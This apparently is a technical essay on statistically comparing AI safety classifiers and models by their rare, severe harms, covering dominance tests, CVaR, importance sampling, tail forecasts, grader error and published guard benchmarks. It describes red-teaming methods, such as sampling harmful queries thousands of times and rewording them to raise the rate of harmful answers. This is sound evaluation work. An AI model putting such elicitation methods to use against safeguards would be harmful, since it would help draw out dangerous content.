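Estimating higher quantiles requires larger samples. Among 1,000 inputs, there is a 37% chance that none has a loss above the 99.9% quantile, so even the highest observed loss may be below that quantile. For the highest observed loss to be an upper bound on the p-quantile with 95% confidence, the sample must have about 3/(1 − p) inputs. That is 3,000 for the 99.9% quantile and 10,000 for the 99.97% quantile, one of the few levels at which A beats B.

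CVaR also depends on how bad the losses beyond the quantile are, so the data can't put an upper limit on it unless the maximum loss is known. A test of 1,000 inputs that finds no severe harm can't rule out severe harm on 0.3% of inputs. On a harm scale that ends at 100, A's CVaR at 99% could then be from 4.6 to about 34, even if its other shares were known exactly.

### Two null hypotheses about dominance

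A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim it rejects only if the data contradict it strongly enough. Most tests of stochastic dominance take dominance as the null. *Nonparametric Tests for Bivariate Stochastic Dominance without Continuity Assumptions* (2018) traces this approach to McFadden (1989). *Consistent Tests for Stochastic Dominance* (Barrett and Donald, 2003) extended it to dominance of any chosen order. To test the claim "X dominates Y", the test finds the threshold at which the two sample curves contradict the claim most, and rejects the claim if the gap there is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

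Rejecting the hypothesis that X dominates Y shows that X does not dominate Y, but failing to reject it may only mean that the sample was too small. *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (2016) calls it "simply wrong" to treat such a failure as a guarantee of dominance. With 1,000 inputs, for example, B usually shows no severe harm, and only severe harm would contradict the false claim that B dominates A.

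A test that uses raw gaps needs a very large sample to detect a small difference in severe harm. B's share of severe harm exceeds A's by 0.04 percentage points. With 10,000 inputs per classifier, chance moves the gap in the share of any harm by about 0.27 points, so the test's cutoff must be far above 0.04. The test needs more than a million inputs per classifier to have even a 50% chance of rejecting the claim. An exact test of severe harms alone has the same chance with about 12,000 inputs per classifier. Evaluators who care about the tail should test each grade separately or divide each gap by its own standard error.

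Davidson and Duclos (2008), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, start from the opposite null, that X does not dominate Y. If the data reject this, only dominance is left. But rejection requires X to be significantly better at every threshold, so the result depends on the weakest of the comparisons. For the true claim "C dominates B", 10,000 inputs per classifier would give roughly these results:

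| Threshold | C's advantage | Advantage divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Any harm | 0.22 points | 1.4 |
| Serious or severe harm | 0.12 points | 1.6 |
| Severe harm | 0.02 points | 0.8 |

For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the smallest ratio would have to exceed 1.645. An 80% chance of that requires about 93,000 inputs per classifier. With 10,000 inputs, tests on a typical sample would reject neither "C dominates B" nor "C does not dominate B", so the question would remain open.

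### Why no sample can prove dominance out to the extreme tail

Davidson and Duclos show that if losses are continuous, no amount of data can reject non-dominance over the whole range. Suppose X looks better than Y at every threshold in two samples of n inputs each. The highest loss in either sample then belongs to Y. At a threshold just below that loss, Y has one input above the threshold and X has none. The gap between their exceedance rates is 1/n, and its estimated standard error is also almost exactly 1/n. Their ratio is therefore about 1 however large n is, well short of the 1.645 needed to reject at the 5% level.

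Graded losses can avoid this problem because many inputs can share the top grade. If Y has k severe harms and X has none, the ratio is about the square root of k. By this approximation, three severe harms would be enough, but an exact test requires five, which B produces in about 12,500 inputs on average.

For continuous losses, Davidson and Duclos recommend testing dominance over a restricted range of thresholds. Evaluators can fix the range in advance or find the longest range over which the test rejects non-dominance. The end of that range works like a confidence limit and tends to move outward as the sample grows.

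Davidson and Duclos also defend restricted ranges on ethical grounds, suggesting that below some level of income, everyone is so deprived that exact incomes no longer matter. The equivalent for safety would be to treat all harms above a cutoff as equally bad, which is much harder to accept. For A and B, this would have the same effect as merging serious and severe harm, which makes B dominate A. Anyone claiming restricted dominance should therefore report where the range ends and how many losses were observed beyond it. *ODC and ROC curves, comparison curves, and stochastic dominance* (2024) lists other approaches, including tests of approximate dominance, which are related to the bootstrap tests of violation ratios.

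Testers who keep going until they find something severe create another problem, because a test designed for a fixed sample size then gives false alarms too often. Arnold, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Betting on Bets*, developed a test of the dominance null that stays valid however often people check the results. It works like a series of bets against the claim, here "B dominates A". The bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes a share λ of it on each input, at some threshold:

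- If only B's loss exceeds the threshold, the money is multiplied by 1 + λ.
- If only A's loss exceeds it, the money is multiplied by 1 − λ.
- Otherwise, nothing changes.

If the claim is true, these bets don't favour the bettor, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. Reaching 20 is therefore grounds for rejecting the claim. A bettor who staked everything on severe harm would have 32 units after five severe harms from B, provided that A had none. But the bettor would lose everything after a single severe harm from A alone, so in practice the bets are smaller and spread over several thresholds.

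Arnold and colleagues applied the test to 849 pairs of baseball results, ranked from an out to a home run, and had strong evidence after about 500 pairs. Those results are common, whereas it takes about 12,500 inputs to observe B's first five severe harms. Arnold and colleagues agree with Davidson and Duclos that a test with non-dominance as its null hypothesis can generally establish first-order dominance only over a restricted range.

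### Ten thousand answers to each query

So far, each input has had one sampled answer. Angell and colleagues studied how much a test can miss by sampling each query too few times. They gave 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak, to five open models trained to refuse such requests. Each model answered each query once by always picking the most likely token, then up to 10,000 times with random sampling at temperature 1. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

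| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, single answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With repeated sampling, Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order changed after 1,000 samples per query.

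The figures in the last column are not harm rates. A query with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer has a 63% chance of counting toward them, even though almost everyone who sends it once will get a harmless answer.

So many samples also give the judge many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag 63% of queries for a model that never gave a harmful answer. The judge flagged only 17.9% of queries for Olmo-3-7B, so if it had the same error rate for every model, that rate would have to be below about one in 50,000, which is too low to explain the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. But the judge may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

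### Importance sampling

Ten thousand samples for each of 313 queries comes to more than three million answers per model. Importance sampling can estimate rare probabilities with far fewer. The idea is to draw from a distribution q in which the event is common, then correct for having drawn it too often. If p is the real distribution, then

estimated rate = average of [p(x)/q(x)] × (1 if x is a severe failure, 0 otherwise),

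where x runs over the draws from q. A result that q produces ten times too often gets a weight of one tenth, so the estimate is right on average.

An evaluator can apply the method to inputs. Suppose again that all of B's severe harms come from prompts about chemical weapons, which make up 1% of the harmful population, and that B lets through severe harm on 4% of them. The evaluator can build a test of 1,000 inputs in which half are about chemical weapons. B would let through about 20 severe harms, compared with an average of 0.4 in an ordinary sample of the same size. Each severe harm has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated rate is 20 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.04%. The standard error is about 0.009 percentage points, and an ordinary sample would need about 51,000 inputs to match it.

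This works only because the evaluator knows where the failures are. Inputs on other subjects have a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so a single severe harm among them would add almost 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, five times B's true rate. If the test leaves out a kind of input, the estimate won't include failures on those inputs, and nothing in the results will show that they are missing.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to answers. They drew answers from a modified model that gives harmful ones more often, then reweighted each by how likely the original model was to produce it. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needed only 500 samples to estimate harmful-answer probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

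The comparison with ordinary sampling left out queries for which 10,000 samples had produced no harmful answer, so it provides the least evidence about the rarest failures. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of a commercial service usually lack. It reduces the number of answers needed per query, but a test still needs as many different queries.

### Forecasting failures that the test did not contain

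Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the far tail of a distribution has one of three standard shapes, so a curve fitted to the highest observed values can be extended to higher ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses this to predict how the most dangerous query's probability of a harmful answer will grow as people send more queries. The method has four steps:

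1. Estimate the probability p of a harmful answer for each test query.
2. Convert each probability to the score −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use.

On such a line, −log p for the most dangerous query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, p is at least 10⁻⁶ for the top 1% and at least 10⁻⁴ for the top 0.1%. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Shrinking it by another third gives a p of about 0.2% for the most dangerous of 10,000 queries, and doing so once more gives about 1.7% for the most dangerous of 100,000.

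The forecast assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. It also assumes that the tail has the only one of the three shapes that gives a straight line, and that the ten highest scores already lie in the straight part. With only ten points, chance also has a large effect on the slope.

In the misuse experiments, forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings for the most dangerous query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. These tests extrapolated to at most 1,000 times as many queries, so forecasts for billions of queries depend on the line staying straight beyond the tested range.

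Forecasts with this accuracy can warn a developer about a danger, but they are poor for ranking. One experiment used them to predict which of two attacking models would find the more dangerous query on a fixed budget. The predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always naming the more frequent winner. Accuracy rose to 79% when the true results differed by more than a factor of 100. B and C differ in severe harm by a factor of two, far below that threshold.

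Angell and colleagues used their own probability estimates to predict worst-case risk on unseen queries, with some success. But they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, which would put versions of nearly every request in both parts. This makes the task easier than predicting risk for new requests.

Extrapolation also needs a quantity that varies gradually below the point of failure, such as each query's probability of a severe answer. Harm grades alone don't provide one. If A's sample contains only losses of 0, 1 and 10, a curve fitted to those values can't show whether a loss of 100 is possible.

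### When the grader makes mistakes

More data reduces sampling error, but not the errors of the person or model that grades the answers. Suppose a grader wrongly reports severe harm on 0.1% of inputs. The measured rate would then be about 0.14% for B instead of 0.04%, 0.12% for C, and 0.10% for A, which has no severe harms. Roughly 70% of B's reported severe harms would be false. The order would still be correct, but B would appear only 1.4 times as bad as A. Because of the extra noise, separating B from C would also take about 510,000 inputs instead of 118,000.

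Equal errors for every classifier are an optimistic assumption. A blocked input needs no grading, so mistakes can affect only the answers that get through, and A lets through far more than B or C. Suppose the grader recognizes every severe harm but also calls 2% of the lesser harms severe:

| Share of inputs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True severe harm | 0 | 0.040% | 0.020% |
| Lesser harms wrongly graded as severe | 0.128% | 0.026% | 0.022% |
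| Measured severe harm | 0.128% | 0.066% | 0.042% |

A now appears to have about twice as much severe harm as B, and a larger test would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. The judge model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment contradicted itself on 4.7% of answers, so an error rate of 2% is not extreme.

Subtracting an estimated error rate is rarely practical, because estimating a false report rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 400,000 reliably graded inputs. Checking by hand takes much less work. In the first case, a test of B on 10,000 inputs produces only about 14 reports of severe harm. To also catch severe harms that were scored too low, evaluators could read every answer that got through, which is about 130 answers for B and 640 for A.

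The measured rate also depends on the definition of severe harm. As Kaur points out, a stricter judge produces a higher rate for the same model, so published rates from different judges aren't comparable.

### The tail of a benchmark and the tail in use

A large, perfectly graded benchmark can still misrepresent the tail if its mix of harmful prompts is wrong. Suppose B's severe harms all come from prompts about chemical weapons, as in the importance sampling example. B has lower mean harm than A when these prompts make up 1% of the harmful inputs, but it loses that advantage once they exceed 1.5%, if the other shares stay the same.

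Evaluators who know the mix of subjects in real use can reweight the benchmark to match it, using the importance sampling formula. If C dominates B on every subject separately, then C dominates B for any mix of those subjects, because each overall exceedance share is a weighted average of the shares by subject. Dominance on the benchmark as a whole does not guarantee dominance for other mixes, and proving dominance on each subject requires enough severe failures in each.

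A test set with the right mix of subjects can still miss the effect of wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of their queries 25 times each, without trying to get past any safeguards. The rewrites often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28%. A benchmark with one wording per request could easily include only the low-probability version.

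*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests building test sets from past usage or a small trial release, which would give a more realistic mix of subjects and wordings. But queries collected before a classifier's release can't include attacks that people later develop against it.

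## What published comparisons have found

The example of A and B shows that a ranking by mean harm can disagree with a ranking by tail harm, but its numbers are invented, so it can't show how often this happens in practice. Most of the evidence comes from tests of whole language models, not safety classifiers, and in those tests the two rankings usually agree. The classifier studies with the most relevant data don't rank classifiers by stochastic dominance, although one includes enough detail for readers to do so.

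### Mean and tail rankings of 11 models

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, gave 11 language models the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three grader models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated the answers. From these ratings, each answer received four scores between 0 and 1: b for bias, f for unfair treatment, e for ethical problems and k for unreliable information. The four scores combine into an any-harm score,

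H = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − f)(1 − e)(1 − k),

which is high if any of them is high. The loss is −log(1 − H), with a constant of one millionth inside the logarithm to keep it finite.

The table lists the models by mean loss. CVaR at 95% is the average loss over the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 per model. The last column is the average loss over the remaining 95%, which can be calculated from the other two columns.

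| Model | Mean loss | CVaR at 95% | Average over the other 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 0.08 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.589 | 3.895 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 | 0.55 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.286 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 | 1.06 |
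| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.988 | 1.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.934 | 1.65 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 1.83 |

Ranking by CVaR instead of the mean changes the order of only one of 55 pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some agreement is automatic, because the worst 5% of prompts also count toward the mean and supply between 19% and 54% of it. But the average over the other 95%, which shares no prompts with the CVaR, ranks the models in the same order as the mean. Models that did worse on their worst prompts generally did worse on the rest too. Similarly, Nitsure and colleagues' toxicity test produced identical first- and second-order rankings on the combined prompts.

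Abhishek and colleagues argue instead that averages hide worst-case behaviour, and that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Their CVaR figures contain no such pair, since any two models that differ more than twofold in CVaR also differ at least 2.8-fold in mean loss. In relative terms, the models differ more in mean loss than in CVaR. The highest mean is nearly 14 times the lowest, while the highest CVaR is five times the lowest. They also present gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat as a case where the tail changes the decision, but these two models rank seventh and eighth on both measures.

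Still, one change of order in 55 pairs probably understates how often the criterion would matter to an operator. Most of the pairs match a good model with a much worse one, and almost any criterion will rank them the same way. Operators more often choose between close competitors, and one of the ten pairs of neighbours in the ranking by mean harm changes order.

The worst 5% of prompts is also not very far into the tail. Failures as rare as B's severe harms would probably not appear among 901 prompts, so reversals like the one between A and B could be common in practice but rarely show up in a test of this size.

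The test also did not hold refusal rates equal across models. A model that refused every prompt could get an excellent score, much like a classifier that blocks everything. Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may reflect refusal or deflection.

### The effect of the scale and the graders

The logarithm changes the distances between any-harm scores but not their order. A rise from 0.9 to 0.99 adds as much to the loss as a rise from 0.99 to 0.999, although the first rise is ten times larger on the original scale. Quantiles and first-order dominance therefore rank models the same way on both scales, but the mean and CVaR may rank them differently.

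Suppose one model's two worst answers both have an any-harm score of 0.95, and another's have scores of 0.90 and 0.99. The second model has the lower average score, 0.945 against 0.95, but the higher average loss after the logarithm, 3.45 against 3.00, because the logarithm gives its worst answer more weight.

The ranking of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B by CVaR depends on how harm is measured. Gemini has the lower CVaR when the loss is logarithmic (3.868 against 3.895), but Qwen has the lower CVaR of the any-harm score itself (0.967 against 0.971). Rankings by mean can also reverse. DeepSeek-Chat has a lower mean loss than Mistral Large (1.296 against 1.322) but a higher mean any-harm score (0.434 against 0.413).

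These reversals prove that the curves cross, because if one model in a pair had first-order dominance, its mean and CVaR would be no higher than the other's on either scale. So on these prompts there is no dominance between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B, or between DeepSeek-Chat and Mistral Large. The curves for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro must also cross, because one model has the lower mean and the other has the lower CVaR. The summary figures aren't enough to determine whether there is dominance in the remaining 52 pairs.

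Neither scale is clearly right. Abhishek and colleagues treat both scores as ordinal, which is enough to test for dominance but not to compare averages. Even the small constant in the logarithm can affect the tail. The maximum score for bias alone contributes 13.8 to an answer's total, and a larger constant of one ten-thousandth would reduce this to 9.2.

Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings. It falls from 1 by 2/55 for each reversed pair, so we can use the published values of τ to count the pairs that other choices reverse. The any-harm rows come directly from the published means and CVaRs, which leave two pairs tied on CVaR.

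| Change in method | Pairs reversed, out of 55 |
|---|---|
| Mean loss to CVaR at 95% | 1 |
| CVaR at 95% to CVaR at 90% | 1 |
| CVaR at 95% to CVaR at 97.5% | 1 |
| Logarithmic loss to any-harm score, ranked by mean | 1 |
| Logarithmic loss to any-harm score, ranked by CVaR | 1 |
| Removing GPT-5.1 as a grader | 0 |
| Removing Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a grader | 3 |
| Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro as a grader | 3 |

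Removing either of two graders changed the ranking more than replacing the mean with CVaR did. Both graders were also among the 11 models ranked, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came first. An evaluator with limited time might therefore do better to check the graders than to debate which summary statistic to use.

### Which differences are larger than chance

Abhishek and colleagues estimated sampling error with a paired bootstrap, resampling the prompts 10,000 times. The 95% interval for the difference in CVaR excluded zero for 44 of the 55 pairs (80%).

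The other 11 pairs include two of those that cross. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B, the difference is about 0.03, with an interval from −0.89 to 0.65. The difference between DeepSeek-Chat and Mistral Large isn't significant either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro are the only pair on which mean loss and CVaR disagree. Their published intervals are for each model separately, 3.30 to 4.25 for Claude and 3.15 to 3.83 for Gemini. Given these widths, the CVaR gap of 0.28 would be significant only if the two estimates had a correlation above about 0.8. Their means differ by 0.014, and each has a margin of error of about 0.06. The disagreement between mean loss and CVaR may therefore be due to chance.

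The Friedman test ranks the 11 models on each prompt and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. The result was highly significant (a chi-squared statistic of 1,630 with 10 degrees of freedom), but it shows only that some of the models differ. Kendall's W, which would be 1 if the models ranked in the same order on every prompt, was only 0.18. Follow-up tests, corrected for the number of comparisons, found significant differences in 48 of the 55 pairs of models.

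These rank-based results are not evidence about the tail specifically, because a model can get a poor average rank by being slightly worse on many prompts, without any severe failures. Each model also answered each prompt only once, so the test could easily miss the rare harmful answers that Angell and colleagues found by sampling repeatedly.

### A model trained to reduce the tail

Disagreement may be more common when developers train models for different criteria. Chittepu and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, from the same starting point. One version used Safe RLHF, a training method that limits the average cost of the model's answers, where a learned cost model scores how harmful each answer is. Another used their own constraint on quantile gaps, with the weights that define CVaR. The results are averages over three training runs:

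| Measure | Safe RLHF | CVaR-weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that the cost model rated safe | 93% | 97% |
| Reduction in average cost from the starting model | 138.5 | 126.8 |
| Reduction in tail cost from the starting model | about 83 | 139.8 |

In the direct comparison, the CVaR-weighted model's average cost was 12.54 higher than Safe RLHF's, and its tail cost was 56.61 lower. The weights aren't normalized, so the sizes of the two differences can't be compared. Their directions are clear, though, because each is more than four times its standard deviation across the runs. Since the two measures rank the models in opposite orders, the models' cost curves cross.

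The cost scale may explain much of this disagreement. Costs can be negative, so a more negative cost for an already safe answer lowers the average. The CVaR-weighted model has more safe answers and a better tail, so Safe RLHF's lower average probably comes mostly from answers that are safe with either model. If every safe answer had a loss of 0, as blocked and harmless answers do for A, B and C, the CVaR-weighted model might also have the lower mean.

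The training constraint doesn't prevent such crossings, because it compares the new model only with the starting model and ignores quantiles where the new model is worse. Chittepu and colleagues expect the gaps at those quantiles to shrink toward zero during training, but they report only the net difference, which can't show whether this happened. With CVaR weights, the constraint also ignores every quantile below the chosen level, so a new model that is no worse at the remaining quantiles may still not dominate the starting model.

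Another version put almost all the weight near one quantile. Compared with Safe RLHF, its average cost was 66 higher, only 88% of its answers were safe, and it did no better even at the quantile it targeted. Its results varied widely across the three runs, so chance may have played a part. But such a constraint puts little pressure on the model to improve its answers at other quantiles.

The same cost model guided training and scored the results, which favours any version that learned to exploit the cost model's mistakes. Chittepu and colleagues therefore also used a separate judge on HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts not used in training. The CVaR-weighted model gave the less harmful answer in 28.6% of comparisons with Safe RLHF, gave the more harmful one in 24.9%, and tied in the rest. This advantage is small given the variation between runs, but a win rate doesn't measure severity, so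 the result neither confirms nor refutes the advantage in the tail. The CVaR-weighted model also tended to score lower on helpfulness, so some of its safety may have come from giving less useful answers.

### Severity curves for seven guard models

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) provides enough data to draw exceedance curves for safety classifiers. Its test set contains 988 harmful answers with expert-checked severity levels from 1 to 4 (128, 302, 299 and 259 answers, respectively). On privacy, for example, an educational discussion of data leaks is level 1, while detailed advice on breaking into a government computer system is level 4. The paper reports the share of answers that each of seven guard models caught at each level.

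Let the loss of a missed answer be its level. To find how often a guard lets through harm at level 3 or above, we add its misses at levels 3 and 4 and divide by 988. ShieldGemma missed 6.4% of the 299 answers at level 3 and 5.7% of the 259 at level 4, about 34 in total, or 3.4% of the test set. The same calculation gives the rest of the table:

| Guard model | Level 1 or above | Level 2 or above | Level 3 or above | Level 4 |
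|---|---|---|---|---|
| BingoGuard-8B | 20.4% | 9.9% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 23.7% | 12.6% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 13.4% | 3.8% | 1.8% |
| MD-Judge | 27.7% | 17.0% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| WildGuard | 36.0% | 23.9% | 8.6% | 4.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 41.4% | 29.7% | 13.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 47.4% | 35.5% | 17.1% | 9.0% |

(The first column differs from the published overall miss rates by up to 1.2 points.)

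In this sample, one guard dominates the other in 20 of the 21 pairs. The exception is ShieldGemma and GPT-4o, whose curves cross. GPT-4o has the lower overall miss rate, by a full point in the published figures, but ShieldGemma lets through less at level 2 and above. The difference at level 4 is only about 15 misses against 17, so this crossing may be due to chance.

A guard can do worse at one level and still dominate, because the curves add up misses starting from the highest level. GPT-4o caught 21.1% of the level 1 answers and BingoGuard-8B caught 19.3%, but BingoGuard's advantage at the higher levels outweighs this. Five of the 21 pairs have a different order at level 1 than at the other levels, but only one of those five has curves that cross.

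The many cases of dominance may reflect the guards' thresholds more than their ability to recognize harm. If all seven guards gave the same scores and differed only in their thresholds, every pair would show dominance. The test set contains no harmless answers, so it can't show how much of each guard's lead comes from flagging more answers overall. Yin and colleagues built both BingoGuard-8B and the test set, partly with the same methods, which may give their model an advantage.

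Matching the false alarm rates could change the order of the curves, because the guards' scores don't follow severity closely. Among 279 queries with several answers at different severity levels, BingoGuard's scores didn't match the order of severity for 80, MD-Judge's for 70, and Llama Guard 3's for 56. WildGuard and both versions of Llama Guard caught a smaller share of answers at level 4 than at level 3. Raising a threshold to reduce false alarms may therefore let through severe answers as well as mild ones.

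The comparison also depends on the mix of severity levels. More than half of the test answers are at levels 3 and 4, whereas mild harm is probably more common in ordinary use. If level 1 made up more than about 69% of harmful answers, and the other levels were equally common, GPT-4o would have a lower miss rate than BingoGuard and their curves would cross. It isn't clear that evaluators should count level 1 at all. Including level 1 answers in the training data for the safe-or-unsafe decision hurt performance on other benchmarks, possibly because those benchmarks treat such answers as safe, so Yin and colleagues left them out.

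The levels are also uncertain. When several people graded a sample of 200 answers, they agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 means perfect agreement). Misgraded answers matter most at level 4, where fewer than ten misses separate the best three guards.

### When the definition of harmful changes

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safety classifiers keep their ranking when an operator changes what counts as harmful. Its benchmark has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 answers. Half of each set is benign, and the other half is split equally among four tiers of harm: low, moderate, high and extreme. The benchmark's strict definition of harmful covers all four tiers, its moderate definition excludes the low tier, and its loose definition covers only the high and extreme tiers.

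These are the F1 scores on prompts when each guard keeps its default decisions:

| Guard model | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 82.6% | 71.4% | 54.8% |
| BingoGuard-8B | 81.0% | 79.1% | 67.1% |
| WildGuard | 79.0% | 74.8% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, loose setting | 58.0% | 64.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 48.3% | 54.0% | 56.6% |

Five of the ten pairs change order between the strict and loose definitions, and the strict setting of Qwen3Guard falls from first to last. These reversals don't show that the harm curves cross, because under the loose definition F1 counts every flag on a low or moderate prompt as a false alarm. A guard that flags a lot can therefore drop to last place even if it lets through less harm than its rivals at every level.

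The F1 scores are almost enough to calculate the curves. Each guard has four unknown numbers: the false alarms on benign prompts and the correct flags in the low tier, the moderate tier and the top two tiers combined. The three F1 scores give three equations, so the false alarm rate on benign prompts would determine the rest. Ding and colleagues could publish that rate with no extra work, and readers could then check for dominance across three grades of harm.

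They also tuned each guard's threshold separately for each definition, aiming for the highest F1 on a validation set. This seems to have gone wrong in places. Because of the benchmark's mix of tiers, a guard that flags everything has an F1 of 66.67% under the strict definition and 54.55% under the moderate one. WildGuard's tuned scores on answers were exactly these, although its default decisions had scored 77.54% under the moderate definition. The tuned scores may therefore overstate the lead of FlexGuard, a new guard from the same researchers that returns a risk score from 0 to 100. FlexGuard's average F1 is also higher than those of the other guards' default decisions, but that comparison favors FlexGuard because its threshold was tuned to each definition.

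Even with a fixed definition, a ranking by average can depend on the test population. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, trained three versions of a guard called LR-Guard, each on a different dataset, and tested every version on prompts from all three:

| Training data | F1 on AEGIS2.0 | F1 on WildGuardMix | F1 on ToxicChat |
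|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 88.0% | 82.9% | 70.4% |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| ToxicChat | 79.4% | 73.8% | 83.7% |

Each version scores highest on prompts from its own training source, so the ranking of any two versions depends on the test set. The scores don't measure how severe the extra misses on unfamiliar prompts are. But an operator whose users resemble those in ToxicChat would lose more than 13 points of F1 by choosing the wrong test set, even without considering the tail of the harm distribution.
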